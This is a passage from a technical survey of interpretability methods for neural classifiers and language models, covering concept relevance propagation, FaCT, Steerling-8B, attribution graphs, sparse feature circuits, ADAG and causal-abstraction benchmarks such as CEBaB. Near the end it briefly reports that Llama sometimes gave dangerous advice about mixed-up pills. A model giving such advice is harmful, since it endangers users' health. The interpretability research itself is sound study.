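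When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP (2024) assigns half the relevance to each, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the tokens that determined the weight. This gives "not" some credit, but nothing in the network implies that the split should be equal.

### Token scores for one concept

Relevance propagation adds up the relevance that reaches a token along every route from the output. In Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation, a user chooses one or more units in a layer, and the backward pass sets the relevance of the layer's other units to zero. The remaining relevance reaches the input only through the chosen units.

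In the original small network, keeping only Service gives "superb" 0.25, "waiter" −0.25 and "rude" −1.0, which sum to Service's contribution of −1.0. Keeping only h2 one layer further down leaves just the 0.25 for "superb", isolating the route by which this food word reaches the Service score. This masking affects only the explanation, whereas SparseCBM's masks change the calculation that produces the prediction.

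Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the method mostly on image classifiers, treating each channel (a unit repeated across all positions in the image) as a concept. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary relevance map highlights the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. The separate channel maps show that one channel responds to red spots, another to black eyes, and two to the dots on the bird's body. Summing each map gives the channel's total contribution, and the dotted texture contributes most.

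People choose the names by looking at example images. Achtibat and colleagues select images in which a channel was most relevant to a prediction, rather than those that activate it most strongly, because a strongly active channel may have little effect on the output. They acknowledge that their names are subjective. If a channel responds to two unrelated things, its name may fit only one of them, even when its total is precise and its map is clear.

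### Image classifiers with exact sums

A designer can also build the network so that its contributions add up without a special propagation rule. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this for images with B-cos networks. A B-cos unit with a weight vector w of length 1 calculates

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1),

where cos(w, x) measures how closely the input points in the direction of the weights, and B is a fixed number. The unit has no constant term, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the input. A stack of such layers has the same property.

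FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder, also without constant terms, between two layers. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the prediction depends entirely on its 8,192 or 16,384 learned concepts. Each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from the pixels. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the logit.

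As with gated concept adapters, contributions that sum exactly to the output don't give the effect of removing one input, because the weights depend on all the inputs. Take a unit with B = 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and two inputs that both equal 1. Its output is 1.39, with 0.79 from the first input and 0.59 from the second. Removing the second input lowers the output by 0.75 rather than 0.59, because it also reduces the first input's contribution to 0.64.

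Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contributions and found that the top logit and overall accuracy both fell faster than when they used earlier importance measures. At an early layer, deleting just a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy, because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. They suggest that an autoencoder without constant terms may learn average features that are always active. A constant that the design was meant to exclude may therefore return as a concept. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, FaCT's contributions still ranked the rest better than the alternatives did.

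FaCT also measured whether each concept stands for the same thing in different images. For each image, features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, were averaged using the concept's pixel map as weights. The similarity of these averages across images, minus the similarity for random maps, gave the C² score. It was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the channels of an ordinary B-cos network. The score correlated positively with the interpretability ratings of all 38 people in a study of the concepts. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was less than 3 per cent lower than for B-cos networks without the autoencoder.

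A concept can have a high C² score without a good name. FaCT's concepts have no names until someone adds them. An automatic labelling tool gave some concepts suitable names, such as "balls" and "jerseys", but called one that responds to people's limbs "flexible". FaCT covers only images, but a text version may be possible, since other researchers converted language models into B-cos networks in 2025.

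### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

Steerling-8B applies a similar idea to a language model that predicts words instead of a single label. Before its last layer, a concept module divides the hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text at one position, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for unknown concepts, and ε is the residual. The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 named topics and styles, which Madsen and colleagues used to label the training text. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts without labels. Because the last layer is linear, the logit for a word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In the later stages of training, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position, which keeps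 the list of concepts short enough to read.

The equation would hold for any concepts, even random ones, because the residual is defined as h − k − u. Madsen and colleagues warn that a decomposition can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the residual accounts for most of h. They therefore randomly drop some of the residual during training, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent later, to force the model to rely more on the concepts. They also tried removing the residual altogether, but kept it because the model's abilities suffered too much without it.

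To measure the residual's share, they divide its absolute contribution to a logit by the sum of the absolute contributions of all three parts. On average, the residual accounted for 14.9 per cent after the main training run and 12.4 per cent after a second stage. Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts' share grew further after instruction tuning. These figures come from the developer. The figures also count unknown concepts as explained, so they don't measure how much of a prediction depends on named concepts.

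Cancellation can make the residual look less important than it is. If known concepts contribute 6 to a logit, unknown concepts −5 and the residual 1, the residual accounts for 1/12, or about 8 per cent, of the total absolute contribution. But the logit is only 2, so removing the residual would halve it. An explanation of a single prediction should therefore give all three signed contributions instead of the average share.

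The effect of editing a concept also depends on how the software treats the residual. If the software keeps the old residual, raising a concept's activation changes the logit by the predicted amount. If it recalculates the residual, the new value cancels the change because of how the equation defines the residual.

Steerling-8B's token scores and concept scores don't yet combine into scores for paths from tokens through concepts to the logit. The token scores, computed with integrated gradients, sum to the difference between the logit and its value at the masked baseline, while the concept contributions sum to the logit itself. One could make the totals agree by measuring the concept contributions from the same baseline and applying integrated gradients to each of them separately. But only 32 concepts can be active at once, so a concept's contribution jumps if it enters the top 32 partway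 along the line from the mask to the token. Gradients don't capture that jump, so the token scores for that concept would not sum to its contribution.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the design made the model less capable. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent over seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. In a better test, they trained a series of smaller models with and without the module and found a small loss of capability that stayed fixed as scale increased.

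### From one concept to another

A path may also pass through concepts at several layers, as simple concepts combine into more complex ones. Concept relevance propagation can trace these connections by following a channel's relevance back to the channels below it. In a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel for "animal on branch" that drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. FaCT's exact sums also extend to concepts at different layers.

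*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) objects that concept relevance propagation depends on the logit it starts from. Its method, interlayer concept attribution, instead measures how much a concept at one layer contributes to a concept at a later layer, whether or not the later concept affects the prediction. In the original small network, h2 contributes 0.5 to the Service score and 0.25 to the logit through Service. The first number measures how the network forms the concept, while the second also includes how the network uses it, so scores will not add up in a report that mixes the two kinds.

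Several attribution formulas could supply the scores, so Kim and colleagues compared them with insertion and deletion tests between layers. A good ranking makes the later concept fall quickly when researchers remove the top-scoring earlier concepts first, and rise quickly when they add them back in the same order. Integrated gradients was the most faithful formula in these tests. The tests mainly check whether the scores rank the concepts correctly, and are much weaker evidence about the size of each score, since doubling the largest one would leave the order unchanged. The work covers only image classifiers.

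Kim and colleagues use another rule that conserves the total to trace activations back to pixels in convolutional networks. They treat all the channels at one position as a single vector and divide it among the vectors that produced it, according to how far each one extends in its direction. The shares always sum to 1. Suppose two earlier vectors, (4, 3) and (0, −3), add up to a later one, (4, 0). The first vector gets a share of 1 and the second gets 0, even though the result would have been (4, 3) without the second. If the second channel stood for praise of the service, the vector that removed the praise would get no credit.

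## Tracing one prediction through learned features

FaCT and Steerling-8B have a built-in concept layer. Most networks don't, so anyone tracing one of their predictions has to find the steps between tokens and output after training. A common approach is to train an auxiliary network on the finished model's activations and trace the prediction through the features it learns.

The result is an attribution graph for a single input. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build the graph from four kinds of node: the input's tokens, the features active on it, error terms for whatever the features miss, and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge from one node to another is the first node's direct contribution to the second. In one example, an 18-layer language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The tokens "Digital",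 "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for those words, which feed features that promote each word's first letter. Those feed features that promote "DAG".

### Building the graph

The feed-forward blocks are the hardest part of a transformer to trace, because they are nonlinear and their neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for them called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it learns to produce a block's output from the block's input. For layer ℓ, the transcoder calculates

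- feature activations: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))
- reconstructed block output: ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over the layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ.

Here x(ℓ) is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and E and D contain learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with 0. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. A feature can contribute to the blocks of all later layers, so a signal that persists through the network needs only one feature instead of a copy in every layer. The transcoders for the 18-layer model had between 300,000 and 10 million features, and those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had up to 30 million.

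Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a replacement model that so often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original's predictions.

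For each text, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the exact difference between each block's true output and its reconstruction, which becomes an error node. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values for this text, as Ali and colleagues do in relevance propagation. Every activation and logit now matches the original's, and everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

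A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between the two, including those through the frozen attention heads. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

About a hundred features are active at each token position, so the graph for even a short text can have millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person has to merge similar features into groups to make it readable.

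Others can now build such graphs with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research.

### Which sums are exact

Before pruning, the edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold is applied, and the edges into a logit sum to that logit. An active feature passes its value on unchanged, so the logit can also be divided, apart from any constant terms, among the tokens and error nodes at the start of the graph. The attributions are therefore additively consistent, even though nobody designed the network for this.

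Like Steerling-8B's residual, the error nodes make the sums exact without explaining anything. Suppose a transcoder trained on the four-word review's network had learned only two features, Praise and Complaint. Praise is 1 if the review contains "superb", which adds 1.75 to the logit. Complaint is 1 if the review contains "rude", which subtracts 1.0. The replacement's logit is then 0.75 instead of 1.0, and an error node supplies the missing 0.25, which is the 0.5 from "pasta" minus the 0.25 from "waiter". No edges lead into an error node, so neither word appears on any route to the logit. The graph therefore implies that deleting "pasta" would not change the logit, although the deletion would lower it by 0.5.

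Freezing attention causes a different omission, as it does in relevance propagation. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG" in the graph, although its initial is the reason the model should continue with D and not N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph would not show.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a similar method. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and treated the reconstruction errors as nodes alongside the learned features. The errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. On sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. But performance dropped severely when they removed the error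 nodes from the running total between layers, so a small part of the variance can evidently contain much of the information that the model needs.

Marks and colleagues also score nodes differently. They estimate a node's indirect effect, which is the change in the output when the node is set to another value and everything after it is free to respond:

IE(a) = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x),

where m is some measure of the output, such as the loss. (When they have a second input for comparison, they use the node's value on that input instead of 0.) Running the model once for every node would take too long, so they average gradients over ten points between the two values, as in integrated gradients. These effects do not add up across layers, because when one feature acts through another, both get credit for the same change. Indirect effects are better for deciding which features to remove, and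 direct edges are better for dividing up a total.

### Correcting a classifier of biographies

Marks and colleagues used their method to correct a text classifier that had learned the wrong cue. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

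A linear classifier built on Pythia-70M got 61.9 per cent of the test professions right, but its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) in 87.4 per cent of cases. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the classifier must have correctly labelled about 99 per cent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

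To correct it, Marks and colleagues computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's accuracy on the training set. They inspected each feature by looking at the passages from a large general collection of text that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed most without it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, including one that promotes words associated with women in biographies of women. They then set those 55 features to zero wherever they occurred, and in one version they also trained the classifier further on the same one-sided data.

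The table gives the test set results in per cent. The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender in about 50 per cent of cases.

| Classifier | Profession right | Matches gender | Profession right, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
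| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features without retraining lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent, and raised it on female professors and male nurses from 24.5 to 84.5 per cent. With retraining, the classifier did as well overall as one trained on balanced data, although its labelled training data included no male nurses or female professors. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography only by how closely its representation matches a list of concept vectors, helped less.

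Selecting features by human judgement worked well in this case. When Marks and colleagues instead used the test labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, overall accuracy was the same, but the worst group's accuracy was 62.9 per cent instead of 76.0. They gave up on repeating the procedure with single neurons because hardly any had an understandable meaning.

In the literature on learned features, this experiment comes closest to tracing and then correcting a classifier's decision, but it doesn't correct just one prediction. The circuit is averaged over many biographies, and removing the features changes the classifier for all of them. The experiment also doesn't show how a particular woman's biography led to the answer "nurse", though the same calculation could be run on one text. The people who judged the features had also built the one-sided training set,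 so they knew what the unwanted cue was. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but the experiment can't show how well the procedure works without it.

### Grouping and describing features automatically

A graph of features can be read as a path through concepts only when the features have names. Ameisen and colleagues grouped and named theirs largely by hand. For example, they merged three features that respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. The same three features might belong in different groups for another text.

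*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. It uses the model's own feed-forward neurons instead of a transcoder's features. This choice relies on an earlier paper by the same team, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which found that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Marks and colleagues had found the opposite for subject–verb agreement, where explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons. Neurons don't have to be reconstructed, so the graph has no error nodes.

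ADAG gives every neuron two profiles for each text. One lists how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token, and the other lists how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely next tokens. To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, replaces negative values with 0, and takes the harmonic mean. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Using the harmonic mean keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, and the researcher chooses how many.

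Next, a language model writes descriptions of each group's two profiles. A second model predicts the scores using only the description and the texts, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores measures the description's quality. On eight groups that people had put together for a question about the capital of Texas, the correlation for inputs averaged 0.774 with the automatic descriptions and 0.779 with an expert's. For outputs, it averaged 0.812 with the automatic descriptions and 0.648 with the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the automatic descriptions, because their result for each group is the best of 20 attempts.

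The full system produced 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the group that ADAG named "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off the group for the first token of a capital's name made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Both results are consistent with a path from the city to its state and then to the state's capital. Switching off most of the other groups individually had little effect.

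### Tracing back from a concept

Naming features afterwards leaves it to chance whether a graph contains the concept someone wants to ask about. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, published in August, start from the concept instead. They train a probe for it and build the attribution graph backwards from the probe's score, rather than from an output token. Their probe is the difference between two averages,

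θ = μ(+) − μ(−),

where μ(+) is the average activation over texts that have the property and μ(−) the average over texts that lack it. The score of a new text is the product of its activation x with this direction after rescaling it to length 1. Because the score is linear in x, the contributions to it can be traced in the same way as those to a logit.

Palit and colleagues built such graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights. For each text, they also built the usual next-token graph, then removed features that appeared in only one graph or in both.

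| Features removed | Sentiment score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the concept's graph | −12.1 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 28.7 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 0.6 | 30% | 2.9 | 67% |

The separation is almost complete for sentiment but much less complete for truthfulness. Part of it could come from the experimental setup, because a feature in a layer after the probe can change the next token but not the probe's score. For both concepts, the output-only sets were also about twice as large as the concept-only sets, and the ablated model was compared with the intact model rather than with one that had random features removed.

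The results were weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, a model half the size. Its truthfulness probe was right only 55.2 per cent of the time, and removing the roughly 11 features found only in the probe's graph left the score unchanged. Removing the sentiment features moved the score further from zero, from −0.47 to 2.40, although Palit and colleagues describe this as correctly reducing the score's magnitude.

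In the later layers, the features in the concept's graph changed little from one layer to the next. Palit and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in either. Two graphs of 100 features with 95 in common score 95/105, or about 0.9. Overlap between adjacent layers was low at first, reached about 0.9 between layers 8 and 12, and stayed there. They measured it on only one text per concept. One would also expect high overlap from the architecture, since each layer adds its output to a running total of all earlier layers' contributions.

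Different texts gave different graphs, but some features recurred. The features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Not all of these features match the concept's name. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 film reviews and was almost equally active on positive and negative ones, so it seems to detect reviews rather than their sentiment.

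This kind of graph connects tokens to a concept but not the concept to the output. The features that belong only to the sentiment graph make sentiment detectable without affecting the next word, so they can't lie on a path to that word. To get a complete path, someone would have to trace both the concept and the label, and show that changing the features they share changes the label through the concept.

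### Concept circuits in image classifiers

Another way to find concepts that nobody listed in advance is to work forwards from the parts of the network that respond most to an input. Kwon, Lee and Choi do this for image classifiers in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025). They start with the neurons whose activation on the image is among the top 1 per cent for the whole dataset. From each one, they look for connected neurons in the next layer, and continue until they find no more. Each starting point gives one circuit, which people name by looking at the images that activate its neurons most.

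A connection between two neurons has to pass two tests. The first measures how much the later neuron's activation falls when the earlier neuron is switched off, as a share of the total fall across the later neuron's layer. The second compares the images that activate each neuron most. If 4 of the earlier neuron's top 10 images are also in the later neuron's top 10, the overlap is 0.4. The connection counts only if its overlap is above the layer's average.

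For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. In a test on 100 images, Kwon and colleagues removed all of each image's circuits from ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, which lowered the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.66. This shows that the circuits matter to the output, but not that each one represents the concept people see in it. In a survey, 33 participants rated the circuits an average of 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts.

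Kwon and colleagues also examined an image of a schipperke, a small black dog, that the classifier had mislabelled as a soccer ball. The logit for the correct breed rose when they switched off a circuit whose images showed features of soccer balls, and also when they doubled the activations in a circuit for black objects. In this case, at least, the traced circuits explain the error, although correcting it required someone who knew the right answer.

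The second test makes the circuits easier to name but may also make them less faithful. For example, a neuron for praise of the food might slightly raise the activation of a neuron for good service. The two would respond most to different reviews, so the test would probably discard the connection, even though a user checking a Service score would want to know about it. The first test sets negative effects to zero, so the circuits can't show one neuron suppressing another. A single concept may also be spread over several circuits, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge.

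### Whether the graph explains the original model

The main objection to attribution graphs is that they describe a substitute for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues accept that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. They compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

Ameisen and colleagues respond by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 has one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit had changed as though 9 had been added to itself, while the approximate size stayed the same. The same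 pattern would give 92 when the final 9 is suppressed, but the model answered 91. They report that the results across their examples were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

These tests only partly use the original feed-forward blocks' behaviour. Attention stays frozen at its original values, so the tests can't detect effects that the graph misses because it also freezes attention. For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers where suppressing the group had the largest effect on the output, which makes agreement somewhat easier to find.

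ADAG avoids half of the objection because its neurons belong to the original model, but its edges still come from a linear approximation with frozen attention. The biography classifier experiment addresses the objection better for practical purposes. Marks and colleagues subtracted the 55 features from the real classifier's activations and left the reconstruction errors in place, so the drop in gender bias occurred in that classifier rather than in a substitute. The drop doesn't establish that the 12 remaining features fully explain how the classifier recognises a nurse.

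The names are less reliable than the edges, because a description can predict where a group is active and still misstate what the group does. Arora and colleagues found such a case with a prompt about mixed-up pills, to which Llama sometimes gave dangerous advice. ADAG named one group of 51 neurons "urgent medication reminders", and switching it off reduced harmful answers from 28 per cent to none. But the group acted mainly at the last position before the reply, and they concluded that it seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general. The drop in harmful answers is consistent with both names, since under either one the model would stop giving the requested advice about pills. Switching the group off during a request unrelated to medicine would help to show which name is more accurate.

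## Testing the path by intervention

Arora and colleagues switched off a group of neurons and the harmful answers stopped, which showed that the group mattered to those answers. A complete path can be used to predict more specific effects of changing a token or a unit, including which concepts will change, by how much, and what will happen to the label. Interventional consistency requires these predictions to be correct at every level above the change.

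### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes both the network and its explanation as causal models. A causal model has variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a rule, for instance by holding h3 at 0 whatever the review contains.

The explanation usually has fewer variables than the network, so comparing them requires two maps. The first, τ, translates the network's values into values for the explanation's variables. The second, ω, translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the explanation. If L is the network, H the explanation and i an intervention, then H is an abstraction of L when

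τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. "Run" means computing all the values with the intervention in place. In words, intervening in the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the explanation.

Suppose the explanation of the four-word review contains only the tokens, Food, Service and the logit. The map τ calculates Food as h1 + h2 and Service as 0.5 h2 + h3, and drops the units. For this review, holding h3 at 0 translates into holding Service at 0.5. Both routes then give a Food score of 2.0, a Service score of 0.5 and a logit of 2.25.

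A variable in the explanation can also correspond to several units. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network compares two pairs of inputs and outputs whether the two comparisons have the same result. For the first pair, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0. The explanation has a single variable for both units, "the first pair is equal", which is true when the two units have the same value. The network's next layer has no counterpart in the explanation.

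This is a constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the explanation has its own group of units and no groups overlap. Food and Service can't have separate groups in the small network because they share h2. Changing coordinates from h1, h2 and h3 to Food, Service and h2 avoids this problem. It loses no information, since h1 = Food − h2 and h3 = Service − 0.5 h2. Changing Food while holding Service and h2 fixed then means changing only h1.

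### Swapping values between two reviews

The theory doesn't settle which values to use in an intervention. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes them from another input:

1. Choose a base review, whose prediction needs explaining, and a source review.
2. Run the network on the source review and record the value of the chosen unit.
3. Run the network on the base review, but replace the unit's value with the recorded one and let every later part recompute.
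4. Read off the new concept scores and the new logit.
5. Make the corresponding change in the explanation and compare the two sets of results.

When "pasta superb" is the source, h3 is 0 because that source contains neither "waiter" nor "rude". Using this value for h3 in the original review raises Service from −2.0 to 0.5. Food stays at 2.0, and the logit rises from 1.0 to 2.25.

For h2, the source could be "pasta waiter rude", which also gives 0 because it lacks "superb". Replacing h2 in the original review lowers Food from 2.0 to 1.0, Service from −2.0 to −2.5, and the logit to −0.25. If h2 affected Food alone, Service would stay at −2.0 and the logit would be 0.0, so the experiment refutes that account.

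The usual summary of many such swaps is interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) defines it as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. Comparing only outputs can hide errors in the middle of a path. For example, the invented token shares for the four-word review give the right logit for deleting "waiter" but the wrong score for both concepts.

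Pîslar and colleagues also swap quantities that are spread over many units. In these distributed interchange interventions, they rotate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of them and rotate back. The change from h1, h2 and h3 to Food, Service and h2 serves the same purpose, although it isn't a rotation.

### Changing one concept in the text

Swaps test the links from units upwards, but testing the whole path from the text requires pairs of inputs that differ in one concept.

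*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) is an early statement of the idea for images. It defines a concept's effect as the average output when an intervention makes the concept present, minus the average output when it makes the concept absent. In the paper's simplest test, a network classified bars as horizontal or vertical. Ninety per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. Changing a bar's colour didn't change the network's answer, so colour had an effect of zero. TCAV, a method that scores concepts without editing the images, still gave colour a score of 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were strongly correlated.

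For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews, because the service in a review, unlike the colour of a bar, cannot be changed by adjusting one number. Tan and colleagues trained and evaluated SparseCBM on CEBaB as an ordinary labelled dataset, but its main purpose was to supply edited pairs. Starting from 2,299 reviews, workers wrote what the reviewer would have written if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five other people labelled each text, and the majority label matched the intended change for 99 per cent of the edits.

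For a pair of texts that differ only in concept C, the effect of changing C from c to c′ is

effect = N(text with C = c′) − N(text with C = c),

where N is the list of scores that the classifier gives to the possible ratings. Abraham and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect. An explanation method has to predict it without seeing the edited text, and its error is the distance between the predicted and actual effects.

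Three measures compare the predicted effect of changing a concept with the actual effect. Suppose the change moves the probabilities of two labels by −0.4 and +0.4, and an explanation predicts −0.2 and +0.2. The cosine distance is 0 because the predicted direction is right. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance is 0.28 because the predicted size is wrong. The third measure compares only the sizes and also gives 0.28.

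Averaged over many pairs, the effects of some concepts on a BERT classifier's star ratings were close to their effects on people's ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars and people's by 1.84. Changing the service from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars but people's by only 0.98. A good explanation of BERT should report the effects on BERT's ratings, even for service, which BERT weights too heavily.

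Editing the input and overwriting a concept score can change the logit by different amounts. In the small network, removing the words about service leaves "pasta superb" and raises the logit by 1.25. Setting the Service score to 0 raises it by only 1.0, as the concept row predicts, because Service contributed −1.0. The extra 0.25 comes from "superb", which also affects the Service score. The edit keeps that effect, while overwriting the score removes it.

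### How well explanation methods predict these effects

Abraham and colleagues compared six published explanation methods with a simple baseline. The baseline predicts the labels that the edited review would have, finds another real review with those labels, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for that review and the original. It best captured both the direction and the size of the effects, though INLP, one of the six methods, tied with it on direction. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the baseline was given the change whose effect it had to predict and labels for all four concepts, while several of the other methods had neither.

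Language models soon made it possible to write the missing review instead of searching for a similar one. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes asking a language model to change one concept while keeping the confounding concepts fixed. On CEBaB, the generated reviews predicted effects better than matching did.

That ranking reversed on a newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which has three artificial datasets covering disease detection, CV screening and violence against nurses. In each dataset, a set of equations determines the concepts, and GPT-4o turns their values into a text of about 300 to 350 words. To change a concept, Toker and colleagues set its value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text. Random choices, including the template and the imaginary author's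 personal details, stay fixed.

They also introduced order-faithfulness, which measures how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes. The following averages cover five classifiers and all three datasets.

| Method | Error (0 is best) | Order-faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
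| Texts edited by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

An order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what random rankings would achieve. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because people wrote its edits, and a language model can imitate how people edit a short review. In the new datasets, the correct text depends on equations that the language model isn't given. The best method's error was 0.16 when the classifier was DeBERTa and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. The lower error for DeBERTa may partly reflect its similarity to the encoder used for matching.

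The two benchmarks also measure somewhat different effects. In the CV data, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, so changing the gender can change all three in the new text. The difference in output then combines the classifier's responses to all of these changes. CEBaB's pairs are better suited to testing one link of a path, because the workers tried to keep the other concepts the same. Neither benchmark tests what happens inside the classifier, so a method could predict every effect correctly and still identify the wrong subnetwork.

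### A graph built from chains of edits

Edited texts can also help to discover a path whose concepts nobody has listed. In June 2026, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, described a method that draws a graph from the text through concepts to the label. It has four phases:

- The language model under study classifies a set of texts, and its own answers replace the correct labels.
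- The same model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, then records which classes each concept supports in each text. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis.
- The model edits the texts repeatedly to create combinations of concepts that the original texts lack.
- An algorithm for causal discovery, σ-CG, infers which concepts influence one another and the label.

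In the third phase, each original text starts a chain of 11 steps. At every step, the model tries to change each concept in turn, for example by removing sensitivity to light from a description of a headache. The procedure accepts the new text only if the chosen concept has changed as intended and no more than one or two others have changed. Otherwise, the model tries again, up to five more times.

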